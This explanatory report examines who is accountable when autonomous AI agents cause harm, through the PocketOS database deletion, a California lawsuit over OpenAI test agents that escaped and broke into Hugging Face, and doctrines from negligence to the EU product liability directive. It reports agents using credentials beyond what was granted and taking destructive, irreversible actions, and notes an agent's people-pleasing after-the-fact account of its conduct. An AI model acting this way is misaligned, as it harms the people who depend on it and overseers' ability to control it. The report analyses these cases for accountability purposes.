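# Accountability for harm caused by autonomous AI agents: finding causes and requiring audits

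## What does it mean to be accountable for what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions in other computer systems with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to write and test software, answer customers and handle routine office requests. Accountability for what an agent does means that an identifiable person or organisation has a duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Accountability is hard to establish partly because an agent can act fast enough to delete a company's records before anyone notices, and partly because several companies usually contributed to the agent.

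IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, finds no consensus on what an agent is but lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. An agent's language model produces only text, so it acts through tools, which are outside functions such as a database, a payment service or a command line. The surrounding program gives the model its instructions and the state of the task. The model writes a request to call a tool with certain inputs, and the program carries out the call and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something stops it.

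Most useful tools require a credential before they accept a command from an agent. For software, this is usually an access token, a string of characters that a program attaches to each request. The service checks the token but cannot check whether the holder should be using it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, produced by six government agencies, warns that attackers can steal tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share among agents or protect poorly, and can then act under a trusted agent's identity. An agent that finds a token on its own creates much the same problem, even if nobody stole it.

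Five kinds of party can be involved in what an agent does. A model developer trains the language model. The maker of the agent product, usually also called a developer, adds the instructions, the tools and the loop that runs the model. A deployer uses the agent in its business, and a user gives it a task. Providers of connected services run the servers or payment systems the agent uses, and may not know that an agent is using them. One company can have several of these roles, and in a small firm the deployer and the user may be the same person.

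### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 involved all five. PocketOS, a small American company, sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It used Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider, hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on the social network X dated 25 April.

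On the afternoon before, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not see, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full authority over the company's Railway account, including the power to delete storage volumes. The agent sent Railway one command to delete a volume that held the production database, the live data customers depended on. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's count, and it also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

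The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to Monday. Crane's statement that three months of reservations were "gone" described the situation on Saturday, before the recovery.

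Four days after the deletion, Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest access possible, and that the interface ran the deletion at once, although the same action on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The accounts conflict on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it gives full access. Abdelwahab described four levels of access and said that a suitable narrower one existed, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the only recent backups had been deleted with the volume, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had only made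 backups look unavailable. Both writers had an interest in their own version, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. The recovery of the data supports Railway's account of the backups. But even by Railway's account of the tokens, the easiest way through its token-creation process produced a token with full access for a minor task.

ABC News asked the other two companies, Cursor and Anthropic, for comment, and Leib reports no answer from either. An older kind of complaint on Cursor's support forum, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, drew a reply that suggests how an agent's maker may see such cases. The reply describes the agent as a tool that runs commands at the user's request, or under rules the user configures, and points to settings that make destructive commands wait for manual confirmation.

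When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this list a confession, and press coverage focused on it. The list is weak evidence because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, these systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and agents can lean toward pleasing the user. The deletion command is stronger evidence because Railway received it and published it too.

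### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Arguments about who was responsible for the deletion often go wrong because the word covers four different claims.

- **Causing the harm.** The agent's command was a cause of the deletion. So was the token's presence in the file, and so was the interface that deleted without delay. To name a cause is not yet to find fault, since a storm can also cause damage.
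- **Having had the duty to prevent it.** This attaches to a role before anything goes wrong. Railway had duties toward PocketOS as its customer, and PocketOS had duties toward the rental businesses. A company can neglect such a duty for years without any harm following.
- **Deserving blame.** On the received view in philosophy, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) sets out, a person is morally responsible for something only if that person controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what they were doing.
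- **Being liable.** Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It can fall on someone who deserves no blame, as when an employer pays for damage that a driver did on the firm's business.

The agent itself can be responsible only in the first sense, because it holds no office, owns nothing, and would not feel the loss if a court fined it.

People arguing about accountability can easily talk past each other, as Crane and critics did on social media. Some critics thought that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's answer: "Didn't give it access, it found it." That answer addresses blame, since nobody at PocketOS meant the agent to have the key. The critics' complaint is better read as one about duty, because a firm that never handed over a key may still have had a duty to keep it out of reach. Crane partly accepted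 this elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes Crane as saying that "having a production key on our computer" was the company's own mistake, but also as comparing the vendors' missing safeguards to car airbags that a driver has paid for and that turn out not to exist.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how insurers might reconstruct losses that involve AI, separates PocketOS's own loss of data and revenue from its possible liability to customers, which depends on what its service contracts promised them. PocketOS could therefore bring a claim against one company and face a claim from another over the same incident.

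### The responsibility gap

An older and more radical worry is that no human is responsible at all for some machine actions. Andreas Matthias gave this worry its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only so far as that person has control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator answers for the results. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator does not.
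2. A learning machine differs from an ordinary one in that its makers do not fix its rules for good. The machine changes them while it runs.
3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, even in principle, predict what it will do.
4. So neither has enough control to be morally responsible or liable for it.

The machine cannot be blamed either, so no one can be held responsible. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that the traditional ways of assigning it cannot close.

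The second step does not fit a present-day agent exactly. A developer normally fixes a language model's parameters before release, and nothing in the accounts of the PocketOS case suggests that the model was rewriting its own rules. But a fixed model can still be unpredictable, because its output depends on all the text it has processed, and no tester can try every combination. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore restates the argument in terms of control: users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent's autonomous behaviour. That is true, but nobody has complete control over a horse, an employee or a lorry on an icy road either, and people still blame a driver who takes a lorry out on bald tyres.

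The most natural reply to Matthias is that people chose to deploy the system and set its powers. *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022), a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, accepts that people chose to deploy it but doubts that this is enough to make them responsible. It argues that people have little control over an AI system once they have justifiably decided to use it, and that taking a risk without negligence or recklessness may not make anyone truly responsible for the bad result.

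The rejoinder is sound as far as it goes, but it protects only a person who took proper care, so the dispute moves to what proper care was. A duty to take precautions ordinarily requires a person to foresee only the general kind of risk. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted that the agent would delete that volume on that Friday, but it was much easier to foresee that a program with a command line might use a key it could access. The PocketOS case still poses a problem for the reply, because no one there decided that the agent should have the power to delete live data. That power resulted from several small choices by different people, none of whom saw the combined effect. Crane made a token for another purpose, Railway's process gave it unlimited scope, someone left it in a file, and the agent had the means to read the file.

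Responsibility gaps also arise without AI. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a review of the debate, cites the ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy in its checks and management, yet the courts failed to identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Some philosophers doubt that the ferry is a typical example. If such gaps arise wherever many people each contribute a little carelessness, the remedies that work on organisations may also work on AI agents.

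*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts philosophers into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it, with constructive proposals in between. It also cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and the active responsibility of those who design and use the systems. This distinction helps because Matthias's argument is strongest about culpability and weakest about liability. A legislature can make a company pay for harm it could not have predicted, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The Cambridge chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias himself has shifted his emphasis toward power. The Irish Times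 (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### What each party could have done

If responsibility rests on choices that people made before the agent acted, the next step is to find those choices. In the PocketOS case, nearly everyone involved made at least one such choice.

| Party | Position | What it could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
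| Anthropic | Model developer | Trained the model to stop and ask more reliably before an irreversible command |
| Anysphere | Maker of the agent product | Blocked destructive commands in software until a person approved them, whatever the model's output |
| PocketOS | Deployer | Kept the token off the machine where the agent worked, tested what it permitted, and held a recent backup with another provider |
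| Whoever set the task at PocketOS | User | Watched the session, or required manual approval for each command |
| Railway | Connected service | Given the interface the dashboard's 48-hour delay, shown plainly what each token could do, and told Crane sooner that offsite backups existed |
| Rental businesses | PocketOS's customers | Very little, beyond keeping their own copy of the next day's bookings |

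The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. It is strongest for Railway, which changed its interface within days so that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours. If that delay had been in place on 24 April, the same agent with the same token would have caused only a scare and a short outage. The entry for the user is uncertain because Crane did not state which approval settings were in force. The entry for Anthropic is the hardest to judge. The agent issued the command even though Crane had paid for the most capable model on offer and had written explicit safety rules into the project. Better training might therefore have helped, but nobody has shown how much.

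The table does not rank the parties either. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* calls the failure of control layered because the agent could reach a token with broad powers, and Railway's storage exposed the live data and its backups to the same command. The damage would have been smaller if either condition had been absent, so each company can truthfully say that another could have prevented it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, lists PocketOS as the deployer and Cursor as a developer, but these labels don't establish who owed what to whom.

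### Where the duties are written down

These duties come from four kinds of rule, which differ in force. A statute is passed by a legislature and binds everyone it covers. A court decision binds the parties to the case, and in common law countries such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, it also guides or binds later courts. Official guidance is advice from a public body. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but a judge may consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done, and a contract can make it compulsory. A technical standard is a shared specification, such as one for storing records or for communication between programs. It is usually voluntary unless a statute, a regulator or a customer requires it.

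Two pieces of official guidance from May 2026 deal specifically with agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. It is meant for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. IMDA presents it as a collection of emerging best practices and calls it a "living document", which it revised after comments from more than 60 companies. The advice has four parts, illustrated with case studies from companies and government bodies: assess and limit the risks before starting, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip end users to act responsibly. On the question that Matthias raised, IMDA holds that humans remain responsible even when agents act autonomously. Because several actors may be involved over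 an agent's lifecycle, it says an organisation should define in advance which of them is responsible for what.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* comes from six cyber security agencies in five countries: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It too is advice, written for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The first half sorts the dangers into five groups (privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability), with an invented scenario for most of them. The second half recommends how to design, develop, deploy and operate agents, then describes the work still needed on future threats.

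The six agencies are more cautious than IMDA. IMDA hopes that organisations that manage the risks well will adopt agents with greater confidence, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. PocketOS might well have thought it was doing this, since a routine job in a test environment sounds low-risk. But it went against the agencies' other main recommendation, never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, because a token it believed could only manage domain names allowed more than that.

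## Can a company escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own?

The courts and legislatures discussed here have rejected the defence that the agent, not the company, committed the harmful act. A company can still defend itself on related grounds, chiefly that it could not have foreseen the act or did not intend it. Lack of intent matters most when an agent breaks into someone else's computers, because hacking laws generally require intent.

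### Chatbots and search summaries

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but airline employees later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. Moffatt asked British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, for the $880 difference between the fares, as Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation* reports. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, released on 14 February 2024, the tribunal awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages.

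The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they rely on it. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement through the chatbot was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. These findings concern the airline's own carelessness, and none of them requires the chatbot to have been at fault.

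Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission "remarkable". According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The airline's argument was also weak on its own terms, because in law an agent or servant acts for someone else, who is commonly liable for what they do. If the chatbot had been Air Canada's servant, that would have been a reason to hold the airline liable.

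The decision is well known but has limited legal weight, because a small claims tribunal does not bind the courts. An employee represented Air Canada, and the airline seems to have offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent takes actions in other systems.

In 2026, a German court heard a better-defended version of the argument. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the Munich regional court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May forbidding Google to repeat the claims. International coverage followed in June, including Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

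Google had long relied in Germany on host privilege, a rule that limits a service's liability for material that other people supply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court refused to apply the rule to AI Overviews. The summaries used their own wording and contained claims found in no source, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left people harmed by machine-generated falsehoods without a legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

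Matthias argued that when no one is in control, there is a gap in responsibility. In its point about remedies, the Munich court instead treated the prospect of such a gap as a reason to assign responsibility to Google. A court can choose who should bear a loss in this way without first deciding whether Google controlled each sentence.

The ruling may be harder to defend on free speech. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that the court denied the summaries free speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. Google is therefore responsible for the text as its own but cannot defend it as its own expression. Google has said it will appeal. The injunction is preliminary, and the fines of up to €250,000 apply only if Google repeats the claims.

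### California's ban on the defence

California has gone further and abolished the defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, with effect from 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges harm by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so it easily covers an agent with access to a database.

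The defendant keeps every other defence, and the section expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. A company can therefore argue that something else caused the harm, or that a careful company would not have expected it. It can also argue that someone else was partly to blame, and a court can reduce what the company pays to reflect that person's share.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as Assembly Member Krell introduced it that January, listed no surviving defences and covered only those who "developed or used" AI. The Senate clarified the position on defences in September, according to the California Legislature's legislative analysis, *AB 316*. The later addition of the word "modified" is useful because many businesses adapt a model that another company trained.

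AB 316 creates no new liability. A plaintiff must still prove a claim under another rule, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

The ban's effect will depend on foreseeability. A company can no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but it can still argue that no careful company would have expected an agent to do such a thing. That argument is riskier for the company because it invites scrutiny of what the company knew, which tests it ran and how it responded to earlier incidents. It should also get weaker over time. A developer who had never heard of an agent deleting a live database could have called the PocketOS deletion a surprise, but the next developer will find it harder to say that about a similar deletion.

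Suppose one of the car rental businesses sued in California over its lost bookings. PocketOS used the agent and Anysphere developed it, so neither could defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, though each could offer evidence that the other was careless. Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent, so the section's wording would apparently still allow it to blame the agent's autonomy. It would then have to explain why its interface carried out the deletion without delay.

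### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, discussed agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. He suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks (Milwaukee Sun, *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to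 consumers*).

His comparison works well when a developer tells an agent to attack a practice target and it attacks a real one instead. It works less well for PocketOS, where nobody told the agent to delete anything. A company may well be liable in such a case, but only for carelessness about the agent's access.

Ferguson's earlier record points to a similar limit. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Brinsa summarises his view as follows: the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC withdrew the Rytr settlement through its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. In its announcement, it said it would continue to hold accountable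 those who use AI to break the law. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement applying Section 5 to AI companies, but it concerned undisclosed ideological steering of answers.

None of this settles what the FTC could prove about an agent. Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court holding supports the Austin remarks, though they do indicate the agency's focus. On 30 September a senior FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Milwaukee Sun describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents.

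### California's suit against OpenAI

California has meanwhile put the question to a court. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack that July, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has yet to answer in court the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so no answer was due by early December.

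The state relies on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to something a whole community shares, such as pollution of a river. California law allows public authorities to have a nuisance removed. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computers connect to the internet.

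Almost all of the alleged wrongdoing is OpenAI's own conduct. The state alleges that during testing, the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models. It also alleges that the test environment was flawed, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that the company misled customers and the public about how securely it tested. If a court accepts these claims, it does not have to decide whether an agent can commit a wrong.

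The complaint also anticipates the defence that the agents acted on their own. It dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. This is compatible with the complaint's other allegation that the models "do not behave predictably", because, as in the PocketOS case, a company ordinarily has to foresee only the general kind of harm.

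According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents that came before the attack and resembled it support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable. "Lost control" could describe anything from a brief, harmless connection to an outside website to a serious break-in. Some of the examples the state describes are grave, including attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

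Those details are part of a second dispute, over subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence). The Attorney General of California says OpenAI thwarted the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly sent public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the state had to sue without the records that would best show what OpenAI could have foreseen.

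The complaint contains only the state's account of OpenAI's position. According to the state, OpenAI says it became aware of the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. That would help OpenAI deny that it intended the attack, but it would also support the allegation that its monitoring was poor.

The state is asking for an injunction, which would order OpenAI to change its conduct, and for abatement, which would require the company to remove the danger. It is also seeking civil penalties, which go to public funds. Compensation for Hugging Face would ordinarily require a separate claim.

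### Where acting alone still matters

A hacking charge would be harder to bring than California's civil suit. Central provisions of the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, apply to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws, both civil and criminal, are poorly suited to extending liability to agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm still agreed with Ferguson that agents do not act independently of their creators.

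*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) argued in August that the law would be clear if a person had carried out the recent break-ins, but that nobody could yet say who was liable when an agent did. This argument is persuasive for offences that depend on someone's state of mind. If the company did not intend the access and a court would not recognise any intention in the agent, the prosecution cannot prove its case. The argument is much less persuasive for claims based on carelessness, where the plaintiff need not show that anyone wanted the harm.

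The gap has some practical importance because the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits under existing law rather than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents and that members of Congress are drafting bills. One possible fix would be to make it an offence to recklessly release an agent that breaks into computers, since recklessness requires only that the company knew of a serious risk and took it anyway.

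### Is an agent like an employee?

The law can already make one party pay for harm caused by another that makes its own choices. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. Extending this rule to AI agents is attractive because the injured person would not have to show which test or setting the company had neglected.

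Much of the reasoning for holding employers liable for their staff also applies to AI agents. A business gives an agent tasks it would otherwise have given to staff, and it chooses the agent's instructions and access, often in more detail than it could for a person. It also keeps the savings, and a common justification for vicarious liability is that whoever profits from an activity should bear its usual costs.

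Under the doctrine, an employer can also be liable when a worker disobeyed instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable after its driver obstructed a rival's bus. The company had forbidden this in writing, but the driver was still doing its work. On that reasoning, PocketOS's safety rules would not have protected it from claims by the rental businesses, because the agent broke those rules while working on its assigned task. An employer is usually not liable when the employee has abandoned the job for a purpose of their own, which an English judge in 1834 called going on "a frolic of his own".

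That limit is difficult to apply to an agent. If an agent breaks into another company's server to get a better score on a test, a lawyer could describe the break-in as overzealous work or as a departure from the work. A court can ask whether a human driver made a trip for the employer or to visit a friend. An agent has no private life outside its work, which is a reason to treat nearly everything it does during a task as part of the task.

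Vicarious liability also normally requires a wrong by the employee. When a driver breaks the legal duty of care owed to other road users, the employer pays because of that breach. An AI agent owes nobody a legal duty, so strictly it commits no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a summary that US courts often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could still ask whether the same act would have been careless if a person had done it. That would extend the doctrine, and the court would have to decide how competent this imaginary person should be.

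Injured people usually seek compensation from the employer because employees seldom have enough to pay, so an agent's lack of money is less important than the loss of an employee's own reasons for caution. A driver who causes an accident can lose a licence, a job or their liberty, whereas switching off an agent is not known to deprive it of anything it values. The people at the company therefore need to be the ones with an incentive to prevent harm.

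A company that rents its agent may prefer to compare it to an independent contractor, since a client is generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness. But a contractor is a separate person or business that the victim can sue. The agent is neither, so the victim would have to find another company to sue, perhaps the vendor. The employee comparison is also little help with PocketOS's own loss, because it explains why an employer should pay outsiders, and PocketOS was itself a victim.

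### Legal duties or personhood for agents

If the missing duty is the obstacle, a legislature could create one. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws. A court could then find that an agent had acted unlawfully and decide which person or company is responsible for it. The proposal would also stop businesses that are tempted to have an agent do what they could not lawfully order an employee to do.

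A legal duty on an agent would still work only as well as the training and controls that make the agent comply, and written rules alone did not stop the PocketOS agent. Many laws are also vague or depend on facts that an agent cannot check, so an agent might refuse lawful work out of caution or guess wrong about what is legal. Any penalty would have to fall on a company, so a legislature could impose the duty on the company directly.

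Legal personhood goes further, since a legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't require being human or conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for legal status in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that advanced AI systems with property and contract rights would have something to lose from conflict with humans.

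Legal personhood for an agent would compensate victims only if the agent had money. A legislature could require each agent to hold a fund or insurance, but requiring the same of the deployer would protect victims equally well without creating a new kind of person. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. A developer might put its riskiest agents into legal persons with small funds and keep the profits elsewhere. People can already abuse companies in a similar way, though courts can sometimes make the owners pay, and a company at least has directors whom a court can question.

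It is also unclear which entity would be the legal person. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. The defendant might be a model, one running copy of it, or the whole group of agents, and a copy may exist for only a few minutes. Some legislatures have already ruled out legal personhood for AI by law, including Idaho's in 2022 and Utah's in 2024.

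## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer and user?

How the developer, deployer and user of an AI agent share responsibility for harm depends on the kind of claim the injured person brings, because no general rule fixes their shares. The injured person can sue any of the three for negligence, but must prove carelessness. A product liability claim needs no such proof, but it applies mainly to companies that made or supplied the agent, and it covers fewer kinds of loss. Contracts then shift some of the cost from one company to another.

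### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

A defendant breaches its duty of care if it does less than a careful person would have done in its position. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a firm could keep its access tokens out of an agent's reach for $2,000 a year, and would otherwise run a 1% yearly risk of losing data worth $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the firm should take the precaution. Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody has a good figure for P for agents.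 Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, explains that courts are more likely to consult industry practice, research and official guidance.

When a developer is accused of training or testing a model carelessly, causation is probably the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff has to show that better training would have prevented this particular act, but a model's output can vary for the same request. Interface adds that agents' opacity makes it hard to connect their misbehaviour to anyone's lack of care.

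The difficulty is much smaller when the carelessness involves an ordinary software control. A 48-hour delay on deletions would have saved PocketOS's data no matter why the model sent the command. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to sue over access controls and confirmation steps even where poor training contributed more to the harm, which would shift liability from model developers toward deployers and connected services.

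### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have traditionally reserved this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The plaintiff does not have to prove a breach, but must still prove causation. The rule also gives companies a reason to do less of the dangerous activity. The objection to applying it to all agents is that most of their work, such as sorting invoices, is not unusually dangerous.

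Product liability does not require proof of carelessness either, but it does require a defect. An agent can cause harm without being defective, as a kitchen knife can. The plaintiff has to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, which is difficult when users have few settled expectations of the technology.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. It makes software a product whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud, and its preamble names AI systems as an example. Information is not a product, so the directive might cover an agent's deletion of a file but not its wrong answer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity,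 but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

Many parties can be liable. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it designed or made, or sells it under their own name. This includes a company that puts its brand on another firm's agent. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so the developer of the agent's language model could be liable too. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

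A deployer that only uses someone else's agent is not on the list, and neither is an ordinary user. Claims against them still fall under national law, which usually requires fault.

Because agents change often, liability also depends on who controls later changes to their software. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

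One defence could weaken this principle by exempting a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. An agent's maker might use this defence for a new kind of failure, but could hardly use it for the deletion of live data after such deletions were publicised in 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence and Germany will keep it.

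The directive's rules on evidence should help injured people most. Suppose that in 2027 a student in Budapest asks a newly released agent to find duplicate files on a home computer, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. Crane mentions a similar complaint, from a Cursor user who lost a dissertation and personal data during a search for duplicate articles. The student's claim would go through these steps:

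1. The student presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. On request, the court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The maker may have to compile documents that did not exist before.
2. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the student shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
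3. Once the student has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the student need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The student doesn't have to explain how the model works.
5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

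The fourth step addresses the problem of proving causation in negligence. Warnings would give the maker little protection, because under the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

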